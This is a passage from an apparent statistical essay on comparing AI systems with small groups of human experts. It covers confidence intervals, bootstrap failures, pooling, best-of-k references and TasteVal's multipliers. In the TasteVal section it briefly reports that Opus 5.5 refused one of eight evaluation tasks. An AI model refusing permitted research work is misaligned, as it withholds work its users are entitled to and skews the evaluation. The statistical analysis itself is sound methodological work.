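The student's result deserves less weight than METR's own analysis because it comes from a forum comment, though the student published the code. The two results are compatible, since the lognormal can describe most attempts well and still fail in the tails. It implies that only about one attempt in 300 differs from the true length by a factor of ten or more, or roughly one of the 286 successful attempts in METR's original suite. With heavier tails, such attempts would be more common, but a typical attempt would probably be somewhat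 closer to the true length than 0.78 implies. An evaluator with two or three completion times per task would then usually get a slightly more accurate average than the table implies, but an extremely slow attempt would occasionally distort it.

### The 28:1 programmer

Claims about how much programmers differ go back to *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), in which Sackman, Erikson and Grant tested whether programmers debug faster with direct access to a computer than when they must wait two hours for each run. Twelve experienced programmers worked on two problems, one involving algebra and the other a maze. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6. This 28:1 ratio was the experiment's most extreme result and made it famous. Sackman and colleagues called such differences perhaps their most important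 practical finding and suggested that employers could make vast savings by identifying and removing poor performers.

The 28:1 ratio compares programmers who were not doing the same task. According to Dickey, only eight of the twelve programmers knew the high-level language that most of them used, and one group had 4.6 times as much experience with direct access as the other. Communications of the ACM quotes Dickey's point that the 170-hour programmer worked in machine language and had to wait for each run, while the 6-hour programmer used the high-level language with direct access. The recorded hours included the waiting time.

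Prechelt (1999) reanalysed the original data in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. When he compared only people working under the same conditions, the largest ratio fell to 14:1. Leaving out the three who did not use the high-level language reduced it to 9.5:1.

Even a fair comparison of the slowest person with the fastest exaggerates how much people usually differ, because it uses only the two most extreme people, and the gap between them tends to grow with the size of the group. If the standard deviation in log time is 0.5, the slowest of three people typically takes about 2.3 times as long as the fastest. With the same standard deviation, the ratio is about 5 in a group of 12 and about 12 in a group of 100.

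Prechelt therefore preferred to split each group into a slower and a faster half and divide the slower half's median time by the faster half's. For the algebra debugging, this ratio was only 3.3 even in the more variable of the two conditions. He also collected data from other experiments, covering 61 tasks and 614 participants. In these, the slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the standard deviation was about half the mean.

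Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) makes the same point with a later experiment by Prechelt. Among people who wrote the program in Java, the slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the 75th-percentile time was only 2.55 times the 25th-percentile time.

These results use different measures, but if times are lognormal we can convert all of them to a standard deviation in log time.

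| Source | Reported spread | Standard deviation (log time) |
|---|---|---|
| Prechelt, 61 tasks | Standard deviation half the mean | 0.47 |
| Prechelt, 61 tasks | Slower half takes about twice as long | 0.51 |
| Jørgensen, 21 tasks | Standard deviation 0.55 times the mean | 0.51 |
| Third Bit, one program | 75th percentile 2.55 times the 25th | 0.69 |
| METR | Noise in successful attempts | 0.78 |

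(Jørgensen measured productivity, which is one divided by the time. This has the same standard deviation in logarithms, and the lognormal was one of the two distributions that fitted his data best.)

METR's figure is at the top of the range but much smaller than the 28:1 legend suggests. Task length probably doesn't explain why the figure is high, because Prechelt found no sign that longer tasks produced more variation. A more likely reason is that METR's baseliners have more varied backgrounds. Most of Prechelt's participants were computer-science students with similar training, and he expected more variation among working programmers. METR's tasks also cover several specialities, so baseliners can differ more in how well their expertise suits a task.

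### Individual scores on research tasks

These figures concern the time people take to finish a programming task. A claim that an AI system matches expert researchers usually depends on how good their results are after a fixed time. A spread in log hours can't be converted into points on a quality scale, so researchers have to measure the spread of scores on each benchmark separately.

PaperBench had the data to show how much experts differ on the same task, but it reports human results only for the best attempt on each paper. For the AI agents, it lists more than 500 individual scores, covering each run on each paper. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the human results in TasteVal varied widely.

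Starace and colleagues could still estimate how much experts differ on the same task by pooling the differences between experts' scores within each of the four papers, as METR did across its tasks. They graded all twelve attempts after the first week, so they could publish the other eight scores without recruiting anyone else.

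## Confidence intervals from one, two or three experts

If an evaluator publishes every human score, a reader can calculate a confidence interval for the average. With only a few experts, the choice of formula can affect whether an AI system appears to beat the average expert. Suppose three experts attempt a task scored from 0 to 1 and score 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80, while an AI system scores 0.85. We can treat the system's score as exact because the evaluator can run the system many times.

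### Three formulas for the same scores

The experts' mean is 0.55. The variance of their scores is 0.0525, so the standard deviation is 0.23 and the standard error is 0.23/√3, or 0.13.

| Method | Calculation | 95% interval | Includes 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0.55 ± 1.96 standard errors | 0.29 to 0.81 | No |
| *t* formula | 0.55 ± 4.30 standard errors | −0.02 to 1.12 | Yes |
| Percentile bootstrap | Middle 95% of resampled means | 0.35 to 0.80 | No |

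An evaluator who used the normal formula or the bootstrap could report that the system is significantly better than the average expert, but the *t* formula does not support that claim.

The normal formula treats 0.23 as the true standard deviation of expert scores, but three scores give only a very rough estimate of it. If scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.12 to 1.44. Three experts who happen to score close together produce a small standard deviation and a narrow interval, even when their average is far from the population mean. As a result, a nominal 95% interval from the normal formula contains the population mean only 81% of the time with three experts.

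The *t* formula allows for this by using a larger multiplier. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. Three scores have two degrees of freedom, because their differences from the mean must add up to zero, so any two differences determine the third.

The same calculation gives a *p*-value. The system's score is 2.27 standard errors above the experts' mean. If the true average for experts were 0.85, the mean of a sample of three would be at least that many standard errors away from it about 15% of the time. The normal formula gives 2%.

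The *t* interval includes every value on the scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is 0.5, which occurs when half of all experts score 0 and the other half score 1. If an evaluator assumed this maximum instead of estimating the standard deviation from the three experts' scores, the normal formula would give an interval almost exactly as wide as the *t* interval.

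### Why the bootstrap stays within the observed scores

Each round of the bootstrap draws three scores with replacement. There are 27 equally likely sequences of draws, but the order doesn't affect the mean, so only ten distinct resamples exist. Three contain one score three times, six contain one score twice and another once, and one contains all three scores. Two of the ten have the same mean, 0.50, so there are nine possible means.

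| Resampled mean | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences out of 27 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The percentile method discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the resampled means. With three experts, the lowest and highest means each come up in 1 round out of 27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the interval runs from the worst expert's score to the best expert's. Running a million rounds instead of a thousand would only bring the frequency of each of the 27 sequences closer to 1 in 27.

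A bootstrap interval for the experts' average score is made from averages of their resampled scores, so it cannot extend above the highest expert's score. An AI system that outscores every expert tested will therefore always lie above the interval, however few experts there were and however much their scores differed. The apparent statistical significance provides no evidence beyond the fact that the system beat those particular experts.

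The interval from the lowest to the highest of three experts' scores misses the population median when all three scores fall on the same side of it. The chance is 1/8 that all three fall below the median and 1/8 that all three fall above it, so the interval misses the median 25% of the time. If the distribution of scores is symmetric, the mean equals the median, and the interval misses the mean equally often. With two experts, the interval misses half the time.

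*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) calls it "backward" to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, because the bootstrap percentile interval is too narrow when samples are small. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) shows that one type of bootstrap interval for a mean is always shorter on average than the normal-formula interval, and warns that practitioners might wrongly conclude that the shorter interval is better.

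More refined bootstraps don't solve the problem with samples this small. In *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, Owen (2025) compared several methods on simulated samples of 2 to 20 observations. BCa, a popular method that corrects for bias and skewness, is also confined to the observed range, and its coverage was too low in nearly every setting he tried. The bootstrap *t* method computes the ratio of the error to the standard error in each resample, so its intervals can extend beyond the observed range. But a resample that repeats one score three times has a standard deviation of zero, which makes the ratio infinite. For our three experts, the ratio is positive infinity and negative infinity often enough that the 95% interval is the whole number line.

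### From five experts down to one

The *t* interval narrows quickly as the first few experts are added. The third column of the table gives the distance from the mean to either end of the interval, in units of the observed standard deviation. The last column assumes normally distributed scores.

| Experts | *t* multiplier | Half-width of *t* interval | True coverage of the "95%" normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
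| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 | 81% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.6 | 86% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 | 92% |

With two experts, the full width of the *t* interval is 12.71 times the gap between their scores. If they score 0.50 and 0.60, it runs from −0.09 to 1.19. If they score 0.54 and 0.56, it runs from 0.42 to 0.68. The second interval is narrower only because the two scores happened to be closer together, so its narrowness can be misleading.

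The *t* formula gives intervals with accurate coverage if scores are normally distributed. In Owen's simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true mean 94.9%, 95.0% and 95.2% of the time with two, three and four observations, respectively. Coverage is less accurate for skewed data. It fell to 90% with ten observations from an exponential distribution, where a few values are much larger than the rest. Completion times are skewed in this way, so an evaluator should take their logarithms before applying the formula.

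Every formula needs some assumptions. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a method guaranteed to work for every possible distribution can't give a useful interval for the mean. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed interval, but for three experts it is the mean ± 0.78, which again covers the whole scale in the example.

One expert gives no estimate of the spread, so the *t* formula can't be used. Other methods can produce an interval from a single score. Portnoy (2019), in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, recalls that the statistician Charles Stein presented one to a class at Stanford in 1965. Portnoy and DasGupta (2022), in *Valid confidence intervals for μ,σ when there is only one observation available*, give the coverage of another version, which extends from the observed value in both directions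 by a fixed multiple of its distance from zero. For 95% coverage of a normal mean, the multiple is 9.68.

If our only expert scored 0.50, this interval would run from −4.3 to 5.3. Its width also depends on where the scale starts, so adding 100 points to everybody's score would make it about 200 times wider without any change in the experts. Portnoy and DasGupta themselves call such results "mainly an intriguing curiosity".

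To get a useful interval from one expert, an evaluator needs an estimate of the spread from another source, such as METR's figure of 0.78 (in natural log units) for completion times.

### Two successes in two attempts

Many tasks are scored as pass or fail. Suppose two experts attempt such a task and both pass. Their success rate is 100% and their standard deviation is zero, so the normal and *t* formulas both give an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample consists of two passes. All three methods therefore imply that every expert would pass.

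The exact interval, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, instead includes every success rate at which the observed result would not be too unlikely. If only 16% of experts could do the task, two chosen at random would both succeed with probability 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.5%. Lower rates make the result even less likely, so the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 1. Five in six experts could therefore fail a task that both of the experts tested completed. With three successes out of three, the lower end rises to 0.29, and with five out of five, to 0.48.

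| Method | 95% interval for two successes in two attempts |
|---|---|
| Normal formula, *t* formula or percentile bootstrap | 1 to 1 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.16 to 1 |
| Bootstrap after adding one success and one failure | 0.25 to 1 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| Wilson | 0.34 to 1 |

The Wilson interval uses the normal formula but calculates the standard error from each possible success rate instead of the observed one, so its width doesn't shrink to zero when everybody succeeds. The repaired bootstrap comes from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). In its simulations, the ordinary percentile bootstrap was as erratic as the normal formula when true rates were 0.9 or 0.95, while adding one artificial success and one artificial failure gave acceptable coverage at every sample size.

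Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several of these methods on 80,000 simulated datasets in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results). They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The simulated results represent an AI model's answers to questions, but the arithmetic is the same for independently chosen experts who each make one attempt.

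The normal formula and the bootstrap both covered the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 results, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. We can calculate what happens with three results under the same set-up, in which every true rate is equally likely. Half of all datasets of three contain either no successes or no failures. Both methods then give an interval of zero width, which can't contain the true rate, so coverage is about 50% at best.

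Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at all four sample sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend them over the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. But Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over many true success rates. If the true rate for a task is 0.30, two experts will both succeed 9% of the time, and the Wilson interval will then exclude 0.30. An evaluator with two experts who wants guaranteed coverage on each task has reason to accept the wider exact interval.

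The *t* formula is a poor choice for pass-or-fail results. When Bowyer and colleagues used it to compare two success rates, it had better coverage than the normal formula, but on the smallest samples its intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

### Pooling the spread across tasks

The three-expert interval is wide mainly because we know so little about the spread. If a benchmark has several tasks, the evaluator can estimate the spread from all of them together while keeping a separate mean for each. The pooled variance is

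pooled variance = Σ(*n* − 1)*s*² / Σ(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of experts on a task, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, and Σ means adding over the tasks. Each task contributes one degree of freedom fewer than its number of experts. Eight tasks with three experts each therefore provide 16 degrees of freedom, and the *t* multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.12.

Suppose the pooled standard deviation is also 0.23. The interval for our task then runs from 0.27 to 0.83 and no longer includes the system's 0.85. The margin is small, since a pooled standard deviation of 0.25 would raise the upper limit to 0.86.

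Half as many tasks would bring most of this improvement. Four tasks with three experts each give 8 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.31. However many tasks there are, the multiplier can't fall below 1.96, and the standard error is still the standard deviation divided by √3. Pooling improves the estimate of how uncertain an average of three people is without making the average more accurate.

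Pooling helps most when tasks have the fewest experts. With eight tasks and two experts each, pooling reduces the multiplier from 12.71 to 2.31. It also allows an interval for a task with only one expert, using the standard deviation estimated from the other tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.23 and 16 degrees of freedom, a single expert's score of 0.50 has an interval from 0.01 to 0.99.

The same method works for times. Suppose three people complete a task in 2, 4 and 16 hours, which gives a geometric mean of 5 hours. A 95% *t* interval calculated from the logarithms of these three times alone runs from about 20 minutes to 70 hours. With METR's pooled standard deviation of 0.78, the interval is 2.1 to 12 hours.

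TasteVal has enough attempts for this calculation. Its 24 human attempts on eight tasks leave 16 degrees of freedom, no matter how the experts were divided among the tasks. But Jaffe and Sherburn would first need to put the tasks on a common scale that doesn't depend on how well the experts did. Their published scale sets a weak starting solution to 0 and the best human attempt to 1, so the best expert on each task always scores 1. A spread calculated on this scale would mix up differences between experts with differences between the top scores that define the scale.

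### Partial pooling and the role of the prior

Full pooling assumes the same spread on every task, while separate intervals assume that data from one task carry no information about the spread on another. A hierarchical Bayesian model makes the intermediate assumption that the tasks' spreads are draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, uses such a model, with a separate standard deviation for each dataset.

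In the simplest version, the partially pooled variance for a task is

partially pooled variance = (*d*₀*s*₀² + *d s*²) / (*d*₀ + *d*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the experts' scores on this task, and *d* is its degrees of freedom. The prior is what the evaluator assumes before seeing these scores. It consists of a typical spread *s*₀ and a weight *d*₀, which acts as additional degrees of freedom. A weight of zero gives the ordinary *t* interval, and a very large weight keeps the estimated spread close to *s*₀ whatever the three experts score.

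Suppose that other tasks suggest a typical spread of 0.15 and the evaluator gives this a weight of 6. The variance for our task is then (6 × 0.0225 + 2 × 0.0525)/8, or 0.03. With 8 degrees of freedom, the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.78. If the typical spread were 0.30 instead, the interval would run from 0.17 to 0.93. Whether the interval includes the system's 0.85 can therefore depend on the prior, so an evaluator should publish the prior and show the result under at least one reasonable alternative.

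A model can also pool the means. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) gives the formula:

estimate = *w* × task's mean + (1 − *w*) × average over tasks

*w* = variance of true means between tasks / (variance of true means between tasks + squared standard error)

If a task has many experts or they agree closely, the standard error is small and *w* is close to 1, so the estimate stays near the task's own mean. If the tasks barely differ in their true means, *w* is close to 0.

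Suppose the average human score over all tasks is 0.45 and the tasks' true means have a standard deviation of 0.15. Then *w* is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0175), or 0.56, and the estimate for our task moves from 0.55 to 0.51. Its typical error falls by a quarter, from 0.13 to 0.10, and the 95% interval is 0.31 to 0.70.

This smaller error is an average over tasks, and the error on a single task can be larger. If experts find a task unusually easy and their true mean is 0.75, the method's estimate would average 0.62. A comparison with an AI system would then overstate the system's lead. Benchmark designers often vary the difficulty of tasks on purpose, so the case for pooling means is weaker than the case for pooling spreads.

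Several groups recommend hierarchical models for AI evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES*, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, that such models remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with a bootstrap that redraws whole groups of related results. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

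Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about a closely related type of model in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST, the US standards agency that published their report, says such models estimate uncertainty more efficiently when well specified. It adds that they rely on more assumptions than simpler methods, though evaluators can check some of these assumptions.

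The tests behind these recommendations used results from AI systems, where an evaluator can usually collect more data to check the statistical model. With two or three people per task, the prior has more influence and the evaluator is less likely to notice if it is wrong. For this reason, Bowyer and colleagues use priors that favour no particular success rate. They acknowledge that an informative prior can narrow the interval, but only reliably if its information is correct.

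### When experts disagree more on some tasks than others

Suppose the true spread is 0.10 on half the tasks and 0.30 on the other half. The pooled standard deviation will be about 0.22. With three experts per task, the pooled intervals will be far too wide on the first group, while on the second they will contain the true mean a little less than 90% of the time. The errors partly cancel over the whole benchmark, but a claim about a single high-spread task would look more certain than it is.

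Three experts per task are too few to check whether the spread differs between tasks. Even when two tasks have the same true spread, their observed standard deviations will differ by more than a factor of six about 5% of the time. Observed standard deviations of 0.05 on one task and 0.25 on another are therefore only weak evidence that the true spreads differ.

Knowing the scale helps more. On a bounded scale, scores have less room to vary when their mean is near the top or bottom. If the mean is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.22, whereas at a mean of 0.5 it can reach 0.5. Pooling very easy tasks with moderately hard ones would therefore understate the spread on the harder ones. For completion times, the evaluator should pool the spread of the logarithms, as METR did.

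### When one expert attempts several tasks

The calculations so far assume that every attempt comes from a different person, chosen independently. When people attempt several tasks each, errors due to their general skill don't cancel out across tasks.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks each expert attempts, and *ρ* is the correlation between one expert's scores on different tasks, after adjusting for task difficulty. In the model of skill, fit and luck, *ρ* is the share of the variance that comes from general skill. The design effect multiplies the variance of the overall average, so its square root multiplies the standard error.

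Jørgensen's datasets suggest a *ρ* of about 0.7 for programming productivity, since about 70% of the variance came from lasting differences between developers. The table applies this value to 24 attempts, three on each of eight tasks, with an expert spread of 0.23.

| Experts | Tasks per expert | Design effect | Standard error of the average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.073 |
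| 3 | 8 | 5.9 | 0.114 |

With three experts who all attempt every task, 24 attempts provide about as much information as one attempt each by four separate people. The simplest correct analysis is to average each expert's eight scores and apply the *t* formula to the three averages. The resulting interval would typically be about ±0.49, compared with about ±0.10 for 24 separate people. PaperBench is closer to having a different person make each attempt. If four of its eight participants attempted two papers each and the other four attempted one each, the standard error of the average over papers would be about 20% larger than with twelve separate people.

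Using the same three experts on all eight tasks also makes the pooled estimate of the spread less precise. Their differences in skill recur on every task, so the data contain little more than one sample of three skill levels. Under the same assumptions, the effective degrees of freedom fall from 16 to about 3.6, and the *t* multiplier rises from 2.12 to about 2.9. The pooled interval for our original task would then be 0.16 to 0.94, which again includes the system's score.

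*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests the design effect directly, using maths problems generated from shared templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 when they came from only ten. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, close to the value for programmers, although templates and people may behave differently in other ways.

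The textbook formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.77, but it grew by a factor of 3.52 on data not used for the prediction. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the 100-template draws used a large part of the pool. When Qiu corrected for this, the prediction rose to 3.49. The same correction would matter for experts only in a field so small that the evaluator recruits a large share of its experts.

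Qiu's results show why a bootstrap that redraws whole experts, with all of their scores, instead of single attempts fails when there are few experts. With ten templates, redrawing whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. On a software benchmark, redrawing whole code repositories gave 53% coverage when the tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one. Estimating *ρ* from separate data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly restored coverage to 93–98% on the maths problems.

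An evaluator with three experts on all eight tasks could do the same by taking both the spread and *ρ* from earlier human studies. If those values were correct, the interval for the average over tasks would shrink from about ±0.49 to ±0.22. This assumes that the earlier participants are similar to the new ones, and nobody has yet published a *ρ* for long research tasks.

Scores from different experts may also not be independent. Colleagues from one research group may share methods and habits, and would then tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. If an evaluator recruits from several groups, the design effect applies with groups in place of experts. If every expert comes from the same group, the scores can't show how groups differ, just as tasks from a single repository could not show how repositories differ.

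## Using the best expert as the reference

TasteVal and PaperBench each use a best-of-*k* reference, which is the highest score among the *k* experts who attempted a task. This is a harder standard than the experts' average score, and it depends on how many experts the evaluator recruited as well as on how good they are.

### How the reference rises with the number of experts

Adding an expert can raise the best score but never lower it. With two experts, the best score equals the average of their scores plus half the gap between them. If scores are normally distributed, that gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the best score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the population mean. The table gives the values for larger groups. Its third column shows how much the best score would vary if an evaluator repeatedly recruited new groups of the same size.

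| Experts (*k*) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Standard deviation of the best, in expert spreads | Average share of the field scoring below the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 99% |

The values in the last column hold for any distribution of scores without ties. If one more expert attempted the task, each of the *k* + 1 people would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the new expert would beat the current best with probability 1/(*k* + 1).

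On an invented task where experts' scores have a mean of 50 and a spread of 10, the expected reference is 55.6 with two experts, 58.5 with three and 61.6 with five. A system that always scores 58 would beat the expected reference with two experts but not with three, even though neither the system nor the field had changed. All three references are far below the top score in a field of 100 people, which would average about 75.

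When *k* differs between tasks, the standard is easier on tasks with fewer experts. The average reference also depends on how the experts are divided among tasks. With 24 attempts spread evenly over eight tasks, the references average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This falls to 0.80 with two experts on half the tasks and four on the other half, and to 0.69 with two experts on seven tasks and ten on the last. Adding experts to some tasks later will also lower the relative score of every system already tested.

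An evaluator who has kept the individual scores can correct for this by using the same *k* for every task. The three experts from the previous section scored 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80. The best scores in the three possible pairs are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.80, so the best-of-two reference for this task is their average, 0.70. An evaluator with two experts on some tasks and four on others could use a best-of-two reference for all of them. The extra experts still help, because averaging over more pairs makes the reference more precise.

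### Comparing a best human attempt with an average AI run

Suppose an AI system's scores have the same distribution as the experts' scores. Its average run matches the average expert but scores 0.85 standard deviations below the expected best of three experts. A single run beats all three experts one time in four. So a system whose average run matches the best of three experts is probably well above the average expert.

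Comparing the best AI run with the best expert removes the mismatch only if there are as many runs as experts. The best of six runs by our expert-equivalent system would average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so it would lead the best of three experts by an average of 0.42 standard deviations even though the system is no better than they are.

Taking the best of several attempts also favors variability. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, measured this by having AI models attempt each of 36 research and engineering tasks three times, with scores from 0 to 1. The typical standard deviation between runs on the same task was 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.19 for Kimi K2.6. By the 0.85 rule, the best of three should exceed the average by about 0.08 for Claude and 0.16 for Kimi, and the actual differences were 0.08 and 0.14. Xu and colleagues warn that best-of-three scores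 give erratic models too much credit.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, most of them newer, on the same tasks. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on average scores but only 0.122 on best-of-three scores. Groups of people presumably behave the same way, so a group with varied scores could have the same best-of-three score as a group with a higher average and less variation. When an evaluator compares the best human attempt with the average AI run, variability raises the human score but not the AI score.

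The best attempt may also have been lucky. If luck accounts for 30% of the variance in scores, it accounts on average for 30% of the winner's lead over the mean. In the invented field, the best of three averages 58.5, but the winner would average only 55.9 on a second attempt. A best-of-*k* reference therefore measures the best of *k* people's attempts, which is usually higher than the best person's typical performance.

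### Why redrawing the experts fails

Adding the experts to the bootstrap to account for human sampling error gives misleading results when the reference is the best of *k* experts. With our three experts, 19 of the 27 equally likely resamples contain the top score of 0.80, so the resampled best equals 0.80 about 70% of the time. It equals 0.50 in seven resamples and 0.35 in one, and it never exceeds 0.80.

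Three new experts from the same field would have an even chance of producing a higher best score than the first three did. Under the bootstrap, that chance is zero, because resampling the original three experts can only leave the human reference unchanged or lower it. The AI system's relative score therefore stays the same or rises, so an evaluator who added this step to account for human uncertainty would make the AI system look better.

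Recruiting more experts doesn't solve the problem. However many scores there are, a resample of the same size includes the highest one at least 63% of the time. The bootstrap works for an average because each score has a small effect on it, whereas a maximum depends on a single score.

If the expert spread is well known from other tasks, the evaluator can estimate the expected best of three as the mean plus 0.85 spreads. In the example this gives 0.55 + 0.85 × 0.23, or 0.74, compared with an observed best of 0.80. Because the estimate uses all three scores, its standard error is 0.58 spreads, compared with 0.75 for the observed best. But the factor of 0.85 assumes normally distributed scores. If a few experts do far better than the rest, the estimate will be wrong, and the evaluator is unlikely to be able to tell from three scores.

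### What beating every expert proves

A system that beats the best of *k* experts has beaten all *k* of them. Let *p* be the share of the target population who would score higher than the system. If the experts are a random sample, each one falls short of the system with probability 1 − *p*, so

probability that all *k* fall short = (1 − *p*)^*k*

If half the field could beat the system, three experts chosen at random would all fail to beat it 12.5% of the time. The largest share *p* of the field that could beat the system, compatible with this result at 95% confidence, is the solution to (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05.

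| Experts, all beaten | Share of the field that could still be better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Beating three experts out of three is therefore compatible with being worse than most of the field. A claim to be above the 95th percentile needs 59 experts with no loss. (The exact interval for three successes in three attempts gave a slightly weaker limit, because it allowed for a 2.5% error at each end instead of 5% at one end.)

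The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and it ignores how far the system was ahead. Using the margin can give a much stronger result. If scores are normal with a known standard deviation, and the system is three standard deviations above the mean of three experts, then at most about 2% of the field could beat it. The drop from 63% to 2% depends on the upper tail being normal, and three experts are too few to test that. If a tenth of the field knows a technique that the others don't, the 2% figure could be badly wrong.

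An evaluator can combine results from several tasks. If a system beats both experts on each of four tasks, and all eight experts are different people, the limit on *p* is 31%. Here *p* is the share of experts who could beat the system, averaged over the four tasks, so the share on any one task could be much higher. The limit is valid only if the evaluator counts every task, rather than choosing the four where the system did best.

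### TasteVal's two multipliers

In TasteVal, experts and AI models use the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't told whether a person or a model wrote its instructions. One automated monitor rejects experiment descriptions that are too vague or that dictate code, and another stops the coding agent from passing on test scores or research advice.

Jaffe and Sherburn report two measures. The compute multiplier is the ratio

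compute the experts need to reach a given score / compute the model needs to reach it

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. If a model first reaches the best expert's final score after 20 hours of computing, and the expert used the full 40 hours, the model's multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares final results regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. For each model, Jaffe and Sherburn combine results across tasks with a geometric mean.

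In the full calculation, the human side of the compute multiplier is a little stronger than a single best attempt, because at each score it uses the smallest amount of computing that any expert needed to get there. That may be one expert early in the task and another later. The newest models are too strong for a direct comparison with the experts to work well, because once a model passes the experts' best score, the multiplier no longer reflects how much further it goes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare these models with Opus 5.0, then convert the result into a comparison with the experts, using models that they can measure against both.

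| System | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

In the standard set-up, only Opus 5.5 has both intervals entirely above 1. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments also exceeded the experts on both measures, with a compute multiplier of 2.11 (1.47–2.96). Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its results cover seven. Scoring every model on those seven tasks barely changes Opus 5.5's compute multiplier, which becomes 2.25 (1.16–4.29).

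Opus 5.5's median run consistently did better than the best human on four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot each run's progress. The best human results on those tasks were selected from at least eight expert attempts in total. If the experts were a random sample and the four tasks were not chosen for their results, up to 31% of qualified experts could still beat the median run on an average task.

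### How much human error would close the gap

The intervals in the table cover the choice of tasks and the variation between AI runs, but the bootstrap keeps the experts' results fixed. We can work out how much human sampling error would bring the lower end of each interval down to 1. The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale and that the human error is independent of the other errors.

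The natural logarithm of 2.30 is 0.83, and the interval runs from 0.14 to 1.47 on the log scale, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.34. For the interval to reach 1, whose logarithm is zero, the total standard error would have to be 0.83/1.96, or 0.42. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the human reference would have to contribute a standard error of √(0.42² − 0.34²), or about 0.25. An error of that size means that a different group of experts would typically change the overall human reference by a factor of about 1.3.

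Averaging over seven tasks reduces the error by a factor of √7, so the reference on a single task would have to vary by about 0.67, or a factor of two, which is plausible. METR's estimate of how much completion times vary, 0.78 in the same units, would imply a standard deviation of 0.58 for the best of three people and 0.22 for the average over seven tasks. The lower end of Opus 5.5's interval would then fall from 1.15 to 1.04. This comparison is rough because the time to complete a programming task is a different quantity from the computing needed to reach a given score.

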